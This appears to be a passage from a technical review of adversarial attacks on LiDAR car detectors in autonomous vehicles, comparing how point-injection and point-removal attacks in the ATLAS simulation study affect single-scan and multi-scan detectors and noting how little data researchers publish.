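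Most of the physical trials used detectors that are now old. Apollo has replaced the detector that LiDAR-Adv attacked, and PointPillars, SECOND and PointRCNN date from 2018 and 2019. The main exception is OBJVanish, which used several more recent networks. The attacks could have become harmless as detectors changed.

*ATLAS* provides the broadest recent evidence, with tests of nine detectors published between 2021 and 2026. Its attacks imitate a roadside laser, not a solid object. One kind adds points recorded from a real vehicle to make a car appear, and the other removes the points in a sector around a real car. The tests use more than 460,000 point clouds made from real drives in the Waymo Open Dataset, and each attack lasts 32 scans, or 3.2 seconds.

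The table gives results for six of the detectors. In the middle columns, the attacker adds 500 to 1,000 points at a fixed place on the road. In the last column, the attacker removes 90% of the points in a 60-degree sector.

| Detector | Scans used | Normal precision | False car accepted | Real car missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32% | 77% |
| LoGoNet, with camera | 1 | 68.6 | 37% | 68% |
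| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 37% | 71% |
| CenterPoint, four scans | 4 | 69.1 | 45% | 59% |
| MSF, eight scans | 8 | 74.4 | 54% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50% | 50% |

*ATLAS* concludes that detectors with better normal performance are more robust to removed points but easier to fool with added ones. The nine detectors rank in almost opposite order on these two kinds of robustness. But the number of scans a detector uses seems to matter at least as much as its normal performance. DSVT, which uses one scan, has almost the same normal precision as MSF with eight, but under attack it behaves much more like the other single-scan detectors. The cleanest comparison is between two versions of CenterPoint that share the same basic design. The four-scan version accepts more false cars and misses fewer real ones than the single-scan version.

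Better detectors' advantage against removal attacks may also come partly from the scoring. A removal counts as successful whenever no predicted box overlaps the car's true box by at least 0.7, so the success rate includes cars that the detector would have missed without an attack. Better detectors miss fewer cars without an attack, which would lower the measured success rate against them. When the attacker removed every point in a 20-degree sector, all nine detectors missed the car in 94% to 100% of cases, so a better detector helps little once all the points are gone.

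*ATLAS* blames detectors' vulnerability to added points on a common training method that copies vehicles from one recorded scene into another. The copies can create scans that a real LiDAR could not produce, for example with points behind a solid body, and a network trained on them may learn to accept inserted cars. This explanation is plausible but not firmly established. In the supporting experiment, one detector was given an extra memory, after which it resisted removal better and accepted slightly more false cars. Retraining without the copied vehicles would have been a more direct test.

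These results are a reason not to assume that newer detectors have solved the problem or that the old percentages still apply. The solid objects don't fit either attack in *ATLAS*. A roof object adds points to hide a car, while Shadow Hack's sheet removes points to make one appear. If newer detectors trust added points more and cope better with missing ones, each object could become more or less effective, and nobody can predict which from a success rate against PointPillars.

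Against detectors that combine several scans, an object's effect depends on how its successful frames are spaced as well as on its success rate per frame. The four-scan version of CenterPoint missed the target in about 47% of cases after one attacked scan and in about 90% once all four scans were under attack. The miss rate fell to around 15% with the first clean scan. An object that works only when the laser lines cross it at the right height, and so fails every few scans, would probably lose much of its effect against such a detector. Two objects with the same average success rate against an older single-scan network could therefore perform very differently against a newer multi-scan one.

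*ATLAS* is a simulation that uses removal rates measured with real spoofing hardware. It leaves for future work whether the detectors would rank in the same order under a physical attack.

For solid objects, part of this work wouldn't require new objects. A laboratory that keeps the scans from a physical trial can run each new detector on them, as long as it recorded consecutive scans and the sensor's own movement. Few groups publish the data that others would need to do the same. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 188 reported no public code, data or other material, and seven reported releasing a dataset.
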